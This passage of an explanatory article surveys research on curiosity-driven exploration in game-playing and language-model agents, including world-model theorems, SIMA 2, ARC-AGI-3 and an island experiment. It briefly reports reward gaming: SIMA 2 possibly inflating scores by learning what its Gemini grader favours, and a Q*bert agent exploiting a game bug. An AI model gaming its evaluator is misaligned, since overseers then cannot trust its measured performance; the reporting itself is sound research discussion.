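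The agent explored 100 unseen buildings from the same collection and 86 from another. After 1,024 steps, using only ordinary colour images, it had seen an average of 74.9% of each building in the first group and 82.4% in the second. The best rival, which built an explicit map and had a depth camera, saw 74.6% and 81.2%. The curious agent's lead was bigger early on (56.5% against 52.7% after 256 steps in the first group).

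The agent brought a way of exploring to the new buildings, which included walking back through familiar rooms to reach a branch it hadn't tried. It didn't bring a world model. The reconstruction was used only to calculate the reward during training, and a reconstruction of one building is no use in another. With some further training, the agent also did better than agents trained from scratch at collecting apples and at finding the place shown in a photograph.

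### Why exploring helps on unfamiliar levels

In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) used a 5-by-5 grid to isolate the effect of exploration. During training, the agent always started in the same corner, and the goal was in a neighbouring corner, four moves away. Reaching the goal earned 2 points, and every other move cost 0.04. In the test, the goal stayed where it was, but the agent started in another corner, eight moves from the goal.

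They compared two agents with the same learning algorithm. One used ε-greedy exploration. The other chose the action with the highest value of

estimated future reward + c × √(log t / N)

where t is the number of steps so far, N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that square, and c is a constant. The second term is large for actions the agent has rarely tried.

Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the test corner, the agent that favoured rarely tried actions reliably found the best route, while the ε-greedy agent did much worse and its results varied a lot between runs. Each agent stored its estimates in a plain table, so neither could guess the value of one square from another. The ε-greedy agent had mostly learned about squares near its usual route. The other agent had also learned about squares that were no use in training but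 that it needed in the test.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in bigger games. On a new level, an agent makes mistakes and ends up in situations it would rarely have met by practising only its best route. An agent that explored more is more likely to have learned how to recover.

They also built EDE, a method for larger games that trains several estimates of future points together and has the agent explore where they disagree. They report state-of-the-art results on Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, and on the survival game Crafter. But the disagreement reflects how unsure the agent is about the points it will get, so EDE is closer to instrumental information-seeking than to curiosity. Its success is evidence that exploring widely helps, but it doesn't show that agents need a reward for novelty.

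### Exploring first and getting the task later

If curiosity gives an agent a good world model, the agent should be able to explore without a task and then do well when it gets one. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, tested this with an agent called Plan2Explore. It explores by repeating four steps:

1. It trains a world model on the images and actions it has collected.
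2. It trains five small models to predict features of the next image. Their disagreement is the curiosity reward.
3. It practises inside the world model, without moving in the real environment, and learns a policy that leads to as much disagreement as possible.
4. It follows this policy in the real environment and adds the results to its data.

An agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module gets its reward only after it reaches a surprising place, while Plan2Explore can estimate in advance where its models' predictions will differ, even several steps away.

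After the agent explores, the researchers give it a formula for the task reward. The agent uses the formula to score its old experience, then trains a new policy inside its world model. It does not practice the task in the real environment before the test.

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, such as making a cheetah run or balancing a pole, rather than on video games. The agent saw only camera images. A perfect score is about 1,000. Plan2Explore averaged 564, compared with 489 for exploration by prediction error and 342 for random exploration. Dreamer, a similar agent that received the task reward throughout training, averaged 695. Plan2Explore got about 81% of Dreamer's score without knowing the task while it explored.

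The results varied a lot by task. Plan2Explore beat Dreamer at making a one-legged robot hop (433 to 337) but was far behind at making a four-legged robot walk (183 to 921). Random exploration beat Plan2Explore in four of the 20 tasks. A little practice on the task helped. In a test on eight tasks, Plan2Explore averaged 644 after 1 million steps of exploration and 150,000 steps on the task, while Dreamer averaged 700.

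The clearest evidence that a world model carries over to new tasks comes from the cheetah. Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer to run forward, then used its data to teach it to run backward, flip forward and flip backward. It did about as badly at these new tasks as an agent with data from random exploration. Plan2Explore did well at all four tasks. Dreamer had learned mostly about running forward, while curiosity had led Plan2Explore to try many other movements.

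The cheetah and its surroundings stayed the same, so the experiment shows transfer between tasks but not between worlds. *From Curiosity to Competence* changed both the task and the world. A Dreamer agent explored four small grid worlds with only intrinsic rewards, then faced new layouts or new rules with only a game reward. An agent rewarded only for empowerment, meaning control over what happens next, couldn't get through a bottleneck to the rest of the map. But some emphasis on control was useful in worlds with random events.

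A curious agent's discoveries can also help a different agent. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) found that curiosity alone couldn't finish Game Boy games, so the researchers used it to find stretches of play that ended in something very new. They worked out each game's mechanics from these stretches to provide hints for later tasks. The curious agents regularly used mechanics that the agent meant to do those tasks didn't know about or couldn't use consistently.

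### What a capable agent must know about its world

Plan2Explore's designers gave it a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, even if no part of its program looks like one.

Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its rules never change.
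- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state, and its policy involves no randomness.
- The agent takes a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it does at least 90% as well as a perfect agent.

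A world model here is an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show how to get this estimate from the agent's choices between goals.

Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. You let the agent choose between two goals for the next 100 pulls, having the door open at most k times or more than k times. Each goal requires pressing a different button first, so you can see which one the agent picked. A good agent picks "more than 50" when k is 50 and "at most 90" when k is 90. It switches at around k = 70, so you can infer the probability from its choices.

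The error in the recovered estimate P̂ is limited by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the lever, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 if the agent can handle 11 sub-goals, 0.07 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. However, the agent may still know almost nothing about rare events. If something happens 1% of the time, the error limit for 101 sub-goals is about 0.015, which is more than the probability itself.

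The theorem doesn't cover agents whose goals are all about the very next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent, even a perfect one, gives no information about these probabilities.

The idea was also tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agent learned to reach longer goals. The training data came from random actions, so the agent didn't need curiosity to learn the model.

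The recovered model covers only the states and actions of the environment in which the agent pursues its goals. An agent that could reach any goal in one Mario level would need a model of that level, but not of the next level or the console. The proof also shows that the policy contains this information, but it doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that can't observe their whole environment.

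Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt to show that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to a new goal. Suppose a light and a buzzer always come on together. An agent can predict both without knowing whether the light sets off the buzzer or the other way round. But if someone unplugs the light, the agent needs to know this to predict whether the buzzer will still sound.

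The theorem doesn't apply to most curious game-playing agents. The Mario agent doesn't take goals as inputs, so nobody can give it a choice between goals. It has a forward model but uses the model only to calculate its reward.

### Robots that learn commands

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, tested whether curiosity helps a robot follow commands it has never practised. They measured how often a simulated robot carried out a new command. The study, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, later appeared in *Science Advances*. Digital Trends reported that curious robots reached a "genuine understanding of language" in about half the time, a broader claim than what the study measured.

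Each robot had two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a camera with 16 by 16 pixels. Each command combined one of six verbs, one of six colours and one of five objects, such as "push left magenta dumbbell", which makes 180 commands. The robots trained on 60 of them and were tested on the other 120, which used the same words in new combinations.

The robots got a reward for carrying out the command and a bonus for varied movement. Curious robots also got a reward when what they sensed changed their internal estimate of the situation. For all the robots, a simulated tutor named any goal they achieved, even if it wasn't the one in the command.

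After 60,000 rounds of training, the curious robots succeeded at 85.1% of the new commands, compared with 41% for robots without curiosity. The robots without curiosity reached 80.8% after 120,000 rounds. Curiosity therefore roughly halved the training time, but as Tinker and colleagues point out, the robots didn't need it to learn the skill.

Curious robots also did much worse on new commands when they had fewer words to learn from. When the researchers cut the vocabulary so that only 48 commands were possible, and again trained the robots on a third of them, the robots succeeded at only 29% of the new ones. With so few combinations to practise, they could do well on the training commands without learning what each word meant.

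Tinker and colleagues also checked for a world model directly. They showed a robot only the first moment of a task, then fed it its own predictions in place of real images. In the example they give, a fully trained robot still touched the top of a yellow pillar. Halfway through training, the same robot had wandered off and predicted an object that wasn't there.

### An "egocentric" form of curiosity

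Brenden Lake, who builds computational models of human thinking at New York University, was impressed that the 2017 Mario agent could learn without looking at the score. But he told the journalist Will Knight that it had "a very egocentric form of curiosity", because it was curious only about things related to its own actions. Lake thinks people also want to learn about things less related to their own actions (Knight, 2017, *Curiosity May Be Vital for Truly Smart AI*).

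The Intrinsic Curiosity Module's inverse-model features can miss things the agent doesn't directly affect. This doesn't seem to be a serious handicap in games. The module's features worked on the new Doom map, where pixel prediction, the simplest way of predicting everything, failed. Leaving things out can help with transfer, because a new level often changes details that don't matter, like the texture of the walls.

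More sophisticated methods do better. Plan2Explore's world model learns to reconstruct the whole image, and it was good enough to use for tasks the agent hadn't trained for. The agent in *Remember to be Curious* also got its reward from predictions of the whole view, but the buildings in that study were static, and the researchers blurred the images before comparing them so that fine detail wouldn't earn a reward. Among the Okinawa robots, those also curious about the tutor's voice learned faster than those curious only about what they saw and felt.

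Predicting everything on the screen only partly answers Lake's objection, because the agent still learns only from what it sees as it moves around. The cheetah tasks all concerned the cheetah's own body, and the building tests measured how much the agent had seen. To test the objection directly, researchers would have to check what an agent has learned about things it can't influence, such as how two enemies behave towards each other when Mario is far away.

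## Do agents explore games without a curiosity reward?

The Okinawa robots could learn to follow new commands without a curiosity reward, but more slowly. Agents can explore without a reward for novelty, as long as exploring helps them with something else. Since 2025, agents built on large language models have also explored unfamiliar games without a curiosity reward, and researchers disagree about whether to call this curiosity.

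### Exploring because it pays

Suppose a room has five levers, and one of them opens a door worth 1 point. The agent pulls one lever per attempt. The room then resets, but the right lever stays the same and the agent keeps its memory. After ten attempts, the agent moves to another room, where a different lever may be the right one.

An agent that always pulls the same lever averages 2 points per room, because its lever is the right one in a fifth of the rooms. An agent that tries a new lever each time until the door opens, and then sticks with that lever, averages 8. The agent therefore learns to test the levers from the game reward alone, but only if the right lever varies during training. If it were always the third one, the agent would learn to pull the third lever without testing any.

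Now suppose a note on the wall names the right lever, but reading it uses up an attempt. The table shows the average points for each approach.

| Attempts in each room | Testing levers | Reading the note first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 |

An agent trained on points alone should learn to read the note when it has at least two attempts and ignore it when it has only one. Seeking information only when it helps earn points is called instrumental information-seeking. An agent with a large enough curiosity reward would read the note even if it had only one attempt.

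Researchers call this kind of training meta-reinforcement learning, because the agent learns how to learn. Over many tasks, training slowly adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the agent's neural network. Within a single task, the weights can stay fixed while the agent uses its memory of earlier attempts to choose what to do next.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) is an early large-scale example. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how DeepMind trained it in XLand 2.0, a program that generates 3D worlds and games, some with other players. Some tasks require experimentation, while others require tool use or a division of labour. An agent may get several trials at a task, and it keeps its memory when the world resets between them, as in the room with the levers.

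The training method has three main parts, none of which is a reward for novelty: a curriculum that guides the agent's learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm with a large memory, and distillation, in which one network learns from another.

Learned exploration doesn't remove the problem of sparse rewards, though. If no training task produced a point, the agent would have no way to learn that testing things helps. It needs some tasks it can solve by luck, which is probably one reason to use a curriculum. The agent also learns only the kinds of tests that were useful in training. If every note it found in training were true, it would have no reason to learn to check notes.

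### SIMA 2 practises on tasks set by Gemini

SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind built it on Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller language models, and trained it mostly on recordings of people playing. The technical report *SIMA 2* (2025) describes this training as essential. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the test tasks in the training games, and the more capable Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

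After learning from people, SIMA 2 can practise in a new game without further human demonstrations:

1. A Gemini model looks at the game and proposes a task that the agent can probably do from where it is.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Gemini watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
4. The attempt and its score go into a store of experience, which researchers use to train the next version of the agent.

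Google DeepMind's announcement of the agent, *SIMA 2* (2025), calls this "self-directed play" because no person has to set the tasks or demonstrate them, but the agent is still rewarded for doing what Gemini asked. The scoring rules also favour attempts without unnecessary actions. If the task is to gather berries and SIMA 2 goes to look at a cave it has never seen, it should get a lower score, whereas a curiosity reward would give it a higher one.

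Something like curiosity can still influence which tasks the agent practises. According to the technical report, the task setter can track the agent's performance and choose tasks on which it is likely to make progress. Schmidhuber and Oudeyer used learning progress as a reward, whereas here it would only help choose the next task.

DeepMind tested the practice loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had kept out of the agent's training. The researchers compared successive versions of the agent on a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. The scores rose steadily until they passed 50 across the whole set, and some were higher than the scores for human play. However, Gemini assigned these scores, and the agent had been trained to increase them. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning what Gemini rates highly, although the researchers had adjusted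 the scoring rules to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos.

Exploration is still a weakness of SIMA 2. Before any practice, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of the 50 categories DeepMind tried in Minecraft, another game it hadn't trained on. On their first attempt at a smaller selection of tasks, people new to Minecraft completed about 19%, and people new to ASKA completed about 32%. DeepMind warns against comparing these results too closely with the agent's, because people tended to run out of time while the agents tended to fail by exploring badly. SIMA 2 also has a short memory because it has to respond quickly, so it can lose track of what it has already tried.

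### Games without instructions

SIMA 2 gets an instruction for each task. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, the agent plays small games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

The benchmark measures how efficiently an agent plays by comparing the number of actions it needs with the number people need. An agent that wanders aimlessly before reaching the goal scores lower than one that quickly tests the right things. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean the agent finished half the levels.

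People can solve all of the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.50%, according to the revised version of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

Astra also has a score of 99.9% from the same day, which is much higher because it was obtained with a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game and manages the information it can use at each step. The 62.7% score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, while the harness behind the 99.9% score uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context (the text and other data it can draw on at any moment). In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize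 Foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to use for like-for-like comparisons. Comparing 99.9% with the 0.50% from March would mix up progress in the models with a change in the harness.

The 37-point gap is still interesting because an agent that explores has to keep track of what it has tried and what happened, and better context management probably helps with this. Poor record-keeping may therefore explain part of what looks like poor exploration.

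These models play without a curiosity reward, but the scores don't show how they learned to explore. They may have practised on similar games during training, in which case their exploration is learned in the same way as AdA's. They may also be using what they learned about games from text.

### Thirteen agents on an island

An ARC-AGI-3 game has a goal, though the agent has to discover it. In *Is this machine playing?*, MIT researchers Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested what language-model agents do without a goal. They put 13 copies of an agent called Eko on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. Eko is Claude Code, a programming assistant, running on the language model Claude Opus 4.7, with a simulated body and memory files.

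The island has raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Its highest point is called the Spire. Eko receives a list of objects with their positions, shapes and colours instead of images. It can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw objects, and the island has no score.

Each session started with the single word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the researchers' program restored the island and cleared the agent's context, so the agent kept only what it had written in its files, which included a diary and a file for knowledge and techniques. The language model's weights never changed. The researchers blocked each agent's access to the simulator's code, the other runs and the internet, so it could learn about the island only by acting there.

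The agents all started in the same situation but did very different things. Eight of the 13 reached the top of the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Four built towers at least ten blocks high. Some used the ring as a basketball hoop or rolled the rock at blocks arranged like bowling pins. Agent 12 never got onto a platform and spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat.

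Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour has four features of play: the agents make up their own rules, return to activities with variations, use objects for make-believe, and are flexible about their goals. They make no claim about whether the agents enjoy it.

Some of the agents also checked their own results. Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two blocks, recorded ten successful cycles in its diary and built a monument to celebrate. It then tried 50 cycles, which took 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down, so the agent worked out that its program had been grabbing the blocks again just after releasing them. It corrected its notes, added a longer wait and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

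### Did the agents learn anything useful?

The researchers then gave the 13 experienced agents four tasks, with an hour for each on a fresh copy of the island. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to 13 new copies of the agent with empty memory files. Both groups used the same language model, so Cloos and colleagues could attribute any consistent difference to the notes.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New copies |
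|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 6 |
| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores, and every agent managed more than 4 blocks |

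The first task requires creating new blocks, because twelve blocks are enough for only two five-block towers. Throwing the rock hard enough creates them, which almost all of the experienced agents had discovered during their 30 hours.

A new copy could also discover it during the test. One copy built two towers, concluded that this was the maximum and kept looking around the island. It climbed a platform, brought the rock down and noticed an extra block nearby. It then threw the rock to see whether more would appear, and ended up with five towers. The automatic message that kept the agent going may have helped, because the agent had already reported that it was finished.

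To check that the notes were responsible for the better scores, the researchers deleted particular pieces of knowledge from three agents' files. They ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each task:

- Agent 2 lost every mention of making blocks with the rock. It went from six towers to two, and its scores on the other three tasks didn't change significantly.
- Agent 1 lost every mention of throwing during a jump. Its time to get a block onto the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the other task, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.
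- Agent 7 lost a false belief that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should build towers by throwing them. Its towers became significantly taller.

This is good evidence that the agents used their notes, at least in these three cases. Written memory can also hold an agent back. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, and had advised itself not to waste time on climbing, but other agents climbed the same platforms by jumping. A single wrong note seems to have stopped Agent 12 from exploring, much as an agent with a curiosity reward can stop exploring when the reward fades.

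The comparison shows that experience on the island helped. It doesn't show that free exploration teaches more than practising assigned tasks, because no group of agents spent the 30 hours practising them.

### A discovery the designers didn't expect

The researchers had built the block-making trick into the island, but they didn't know about the jumping throw. A block thrown straight up from the ground at full speed doesn't go high enough to land on the Spire. A block goes much higher if the agent throws it while jumping upwards.

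Agent 1 came across this in hour 6. It had expected a block thrown during a jump to reach a height of about 26, but the block reached 32.24. The agent suggested that the block was picking up some of the agent's upward speed. If so, a block thrown on the way down should not go as high as one thrown from the ground, even though it would be released from higher up. A throw from the ground had reached 19.55. The agent then threw a block while falling, and it reached only 16.27.

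The simulator's code confirms the explanation:

launch velocity = throw velocity + 6 upwards + 0.35 × velocity of the body

When the agent throws a block straight up at the maximum speed of 10, the block leaves at 16 if the agent is standing still, 19.5 if the agent is rising at 10, and 14.25 if the agent is falling at 5. The researchers had an AI programming assistant write the code, and it added the last term, which their description of the island didn't include.

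Six of the 13 agents made this discovery, between hour 5 and hour 23. Cloos and colleagues counted an agent only if it explained that the block takes on some of the body's velocity and ran a test that ruled out the extra height of the release as the cause. Seven agents had notes about throwing during a jump, so the count is higher if it requires only the technique and not the explanation.

The agents' explanations weren't always this good. One agent compared measurements that weren't comparable and decided that the ring flew further than other objects because its shape was more aerodynamic, but the island has no air resistance.

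### How much came from the prompt?

One of the agents' files described Eko as "naturally curious", easily bored and fond of exploring. To test whether the agents explored because they were told to, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this file and with much shorter instructions. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

So the description of Eko's personality probably doesn't explain the behaviour, but the agent still had other encouragement. The memory files still contained instructions to record techniques and to write down what would confirm or refute a hypothesis, which may have prompted some of the experiments. The agent also still received automatic messages telling it to continue. In earlier trials, agents without hourly resets had become less active after a few hours and often got stuck doing nothing. The 30 hours of activity therefore depended partly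 on the program that kept restarting the agent.

The curious description wasn't enough to make every model explore, either. Five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the same description but did a much narrower range of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower. They also spent more time resting or editing their files. These agents ran in different programming assistants, so the language models might not be the only cause of the difference.

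Language models also did much of the judging. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the agents' activities into categories, and Claude Opus 5 scored how playful they were. Agents running on Opus 4.7 got play scores about five times as high as agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Because Opus 5 is from the same family as Opus 4.7, it might score Opus agents higher for the way they describe what they are doing, although it was instructed to score actions and not descriptions. This problem is less likely in the four later tasks, which are scored by time or by counts of blocks and objects.

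### Are these agents curious?

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue that current language-model agents are not curious. Their argument is about definitions and design, and they report no new experiment.

Their starting point is that a language model in use is a fixed function. It turns the text in its context into probabilities for the next piece of text. Choosing more random outputs, searching through several answers or looking things up changes what goes into the function or how the program picks from the results, but the function stays the same. They conclude that these agents "explore stochastically", and they want to reserve the word "curious" for an agent that does four things:

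1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. It improves these predictions using what it observes during the task.
3. It chooses actions because it expects to learn from them.
4. It keeps what it has learned after the observations have left its context.

An agent that also chooses its own questions would be curious in an open-ended way.

Suppose an agent is studying a new material. Amayuelas and colleagues would call it curious if it held several competing hypotheses, worked out what each one predicts for every possible experiment, and ran the experiment that best distinguishes between them. Coming up with many different ideas and testing them in any order would not be enough, even if the agent added the failures to its context.

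The fixed function matters less to the argument than it first appears. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that an agent could store its predictions in written notes. They cite WorldLLM, which keeps its hypotheses in ordinary language, as meeting all four conditions without changing the model's weights. They also accept that a model can improve its predictions as its context fills up, which would satisfy the first two conditions.

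Their main objection is about the third condition. Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, saves useful code for later. It learns from experience in some sense, but this memory isn't enough, because no part of the agent predicts what will happen and checks the prediction. It therefore can't choose actions based on what they would teach it. SIMA 2 has a related problem because its weights improve between rounds of practice, not while it is deciding what to try next.

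*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* doesn't discuss the island agents, but Agent 1's work on the jumping throw fits the four conditions quite well. The agent made a prediction, found that it was wrong, changed its explanation and kept the result after the next reset. It seems to have made the throw on the way down only to test the explanation, so even the third condition looks satisfied. But this is one episode, and the researchers picked it because it was a good example. Nothing in Eko's design makes it prefer informative actions, and Agent 12 gave up on climbing after very little testing.

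Amayuelas and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to offer an agent several actions that are about equally useful for its task and check whether it prefers the most informative one. Switching off whatever signal rewards learning should then remove the preference. The first part would be easy to run on the island, but the second is harder because Eko has no separate curiosity signal. For systems whose inner workings are hard to inspect, Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which leaves open whether the agents have it.

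Much of this disagreement is about what the word should mean. Cloos and colleagues describe behaviour, while Amayuelas and colleagues ask what produces it. The distinction still matters in practice. An agent that explores because of a prompt or a trained habit may stop when the prompt changes or the situation is unfamiliar, whereas one that seeks whatever would improve its predictions has a reason to explore anywhere.

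### Can a model with fixed weights support a curiosity reward?

In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) asked whether in-context learning could be used to calculate a curiosity reward that matches information gain. In this kind of learning, a model gets better at predicting something from the examples in its context, with no change to its weights.

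They first trained a model to predict observations in many randomly chosen environments, then froze its weights. A separate policy learned to choose actions, with a reward based on the frozen model's predictions. Their new reward measures how much an observation helps with predicting everything that comes after it:

curiosity reward = sum over later observations of [log p(with this observation) − log p(without it)]

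Here p is the probability the model gives to what actually happened next. The program gets the second probability by running the model again without the observation.

For the coin that has either two heads or two tails, the model gives the second flip a probability of 1 if it has seen the first flip and 1/2 if it hasn't. The difference in log probability is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit. The third flip adds nothing, because the second flip has already revealed which coin it is. The first flip therefore earns 1 bit, which equals its information gain. A flip of a fair coin earns nothing, because it doesn't help to predict any other flip.

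This works less well when one observation directly affects the next, which creates another version of the noisy-TV problem. Suppose a teleporter sends the agent to one of four rooms at random, and the agent already knows this. Seeing which room it has landed in teaches it nothing about how the world works, but it does help to predict the next observation, because the agent will still be in the same room. Without that observation, the model gives the right room a probability of 1/4, so the agent earns a reward of 2 bits each time it uses the teleporter.

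Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions can match information gain in every environment that has both randomness and this kind of dependence between steps. When each experiment is separate, as with the coins, their reward approaches information gain as the agent collects more observations. An older reward based on learning progress also works in that case.

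They tested this in three settings. In the first, the agent had to learn the shape of an unknown function by measuring it at different points, some of which gave very noisy results. The second was the code-breaking game Mastermind, and the third was Alchemy, in which the agent works out how potions change stones. In noisy versions of the two games, one colour of peg or one type of stone gave random results. An agent rewarded for surprise did about as well as the others without noise, but with noise it did worse in all three settings than an agent that chose at random. The other two rewards still worked well with noise.

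These experiments show that learning without any change to the weights can guide exploration, so fixed weights alone don't rule out curiosity. They don't show that a chatbot or an agent like Eko is curious, because the researchers trained their prediction models for each setting and added the curiosity reward themselves. Amayuelas and colleagues cite the work as a step towards their third condition, but point out that the learning is still lost when the context is gone.

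Most video games are more like the teleporter than the coins, because Mario's current position affects what the next screen shows. If a game also has randomness, the new reward is only an approximation. If it has none, plain surprise already equals information gain for a model that predicts as well as its experience allows, so the simplest curiosity reward would be enough.

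## Can an agent that plays games find out about the world outside the game?

An agent that plays Montezuma's Revenge could learn about three things:

- **The rules** are how the designers meant the game to work. Keys open doors, and skulls kill.
- **The program** is the software that actually runs the game, including its mistakes. In Atari research, this usually means the original game code inside an emulator, which imitates the old console.
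- **The outside world** is everything else, such as the researchers and the machines in their laboratory.

Agents learn a lot about the rules of their game, and some have found bugs in the game's program by accident. Agents trained only on a game have shown no sign of knowing about the outside world, and there are good reasons to expect this.

### Evidence, representation and training

To learn a fact about any of these, an agent needs evidence of the fact in its observations, a way to represent it, and training that rewards the agent for predicting or using it.

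An observation is evidence only if the fact makes it more or less likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the fact is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Suppose a game runs on either a slow computer or a fast one, and the agent starts with even odds. If the screens are exactly the same on both, what the agent sees is equally likely on either computer, so the odds stay even for as long as it plays. But suppose the slow computer skips 2% of frames and the fast one skips 1%. Each skipped frame doubles the odds that the computer is slow, and each normal frame lowers them by about 1%. After 1,000 frames, 20 of them skipped, the odds are about 50 to 1 that the computer is slow.

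Even then, the agent may have learned only that about 2% of frames are skipped. If it can't represent computers, it can only represent the skipped frames as another feature of the game, like the rolling skull. If they don't affect the score, an agent trained to score points gains nothing by tracking them.

A curiosity reward helps with training because it can make the agent look for things that earn no points. It may also lead the agent to places with more evidence, but it can't add evidence to the screen. When both computers produce the same screens, the information gain about the computer is zero whatever the agent does. A reward for prediction error doesn't help either, because it disappears once the agent can predict every screen, even if the agent knows nothing about the computer. The features used by the Intrinsic Curiosity Module could even hide the skipped frames, since the agent's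 actions don't cause them.

The proof that capable agents must contain world models covers only the environment where the agent pursues its goals, so it does not show that a game-playing agent can find out about the world outside the game.

### What AlphaZero and MuZero can learn

AlphaZero started with the rules of chess, Go or shogi and learned by playing against itself. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), a win at chess counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

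AlphaZero trains by playing board games against itself. Each position follows exactly from the previous one and the move played, and AlphaZero chooses the moves for both sides. Its network learns to predict the result of the game and the moves that its search selects most often. It could play indefinitely without receiving any useful evidence about DeepMind's offices, and its training wouldn't reward it for using such evidence even if it had any.

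The earlier AlphaGo did receive some evidence about people, because it trained on positions from tens of thousands of human games. It could learn which moves people tend to play, but it had no way of connecting those moves with living beings outside the game.

MuZero doesn't start with a model of the rules, so it has to learn one. Its model turns the current screen or board into a list of numbers, then predicts how the list changes after each move. DeepMind trained it to reduce this error:

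training error = error in reward + error in value + error in move probabilities

The program adds up the model's errors in predicting reward, value and move probabilities over several future moves, along with a small penalty for large network weights. The value is the model's estimate of total future reward, and the move probabilities should match the choices that MuZero's search makes. The model never has to reproduce the next screen, so it can drop anything that doesn't help with these three predictions.

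For example, Pitfall shows the name of its publisher, Activision, at the bottom of the screen. This is evidence about the outside world, but it stays the same throughout the game and doesn't affect the score, so MuZero's training doesn't push the model to keep it. A model that predicted every pixel would learn the shapes of the letters, but not that Activision was a company. A curious agent would soon stop getting a reward for seeing the name, because it would no longer be new.

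### Bugs that agents have found

Agents get much better evidence about the program, because a bug can change the screen or the score. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes such a case in Q*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms.

They trained their agents with an evolution strategy, which repeats three steps:

1. It makes 798 copies of a neural network and adds random noise to the 1.7 million numbers in each copy.
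2. Each copy plays one game.
3. It averages the 50 networks with the highest scores, giving the best ones more weight, and uses the result to make the next 798 copies.

One of the resulting networks completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game should have moved on to the second level. Instead, the platforms started to blink and the score rose quickly to nearly a million points before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't know why this happens.

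The network didn't trigger the bug reliably. It got a low score in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in how they started. It had learned moves that sometimes set off the bug, but it hadn't learned how the bug works, let alone that a computer program is behind it.

Another of their networks found a trick that didn't rely on a bug, though the designers probably didn't intend it. The agent waited until an enemy was right next to it and then jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points for an extra life, so the agent could keep repeating the trick.

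Curiosity played no part in either case. The evolution strategy selected networks by their game scores alone, and the variety came from random noise.

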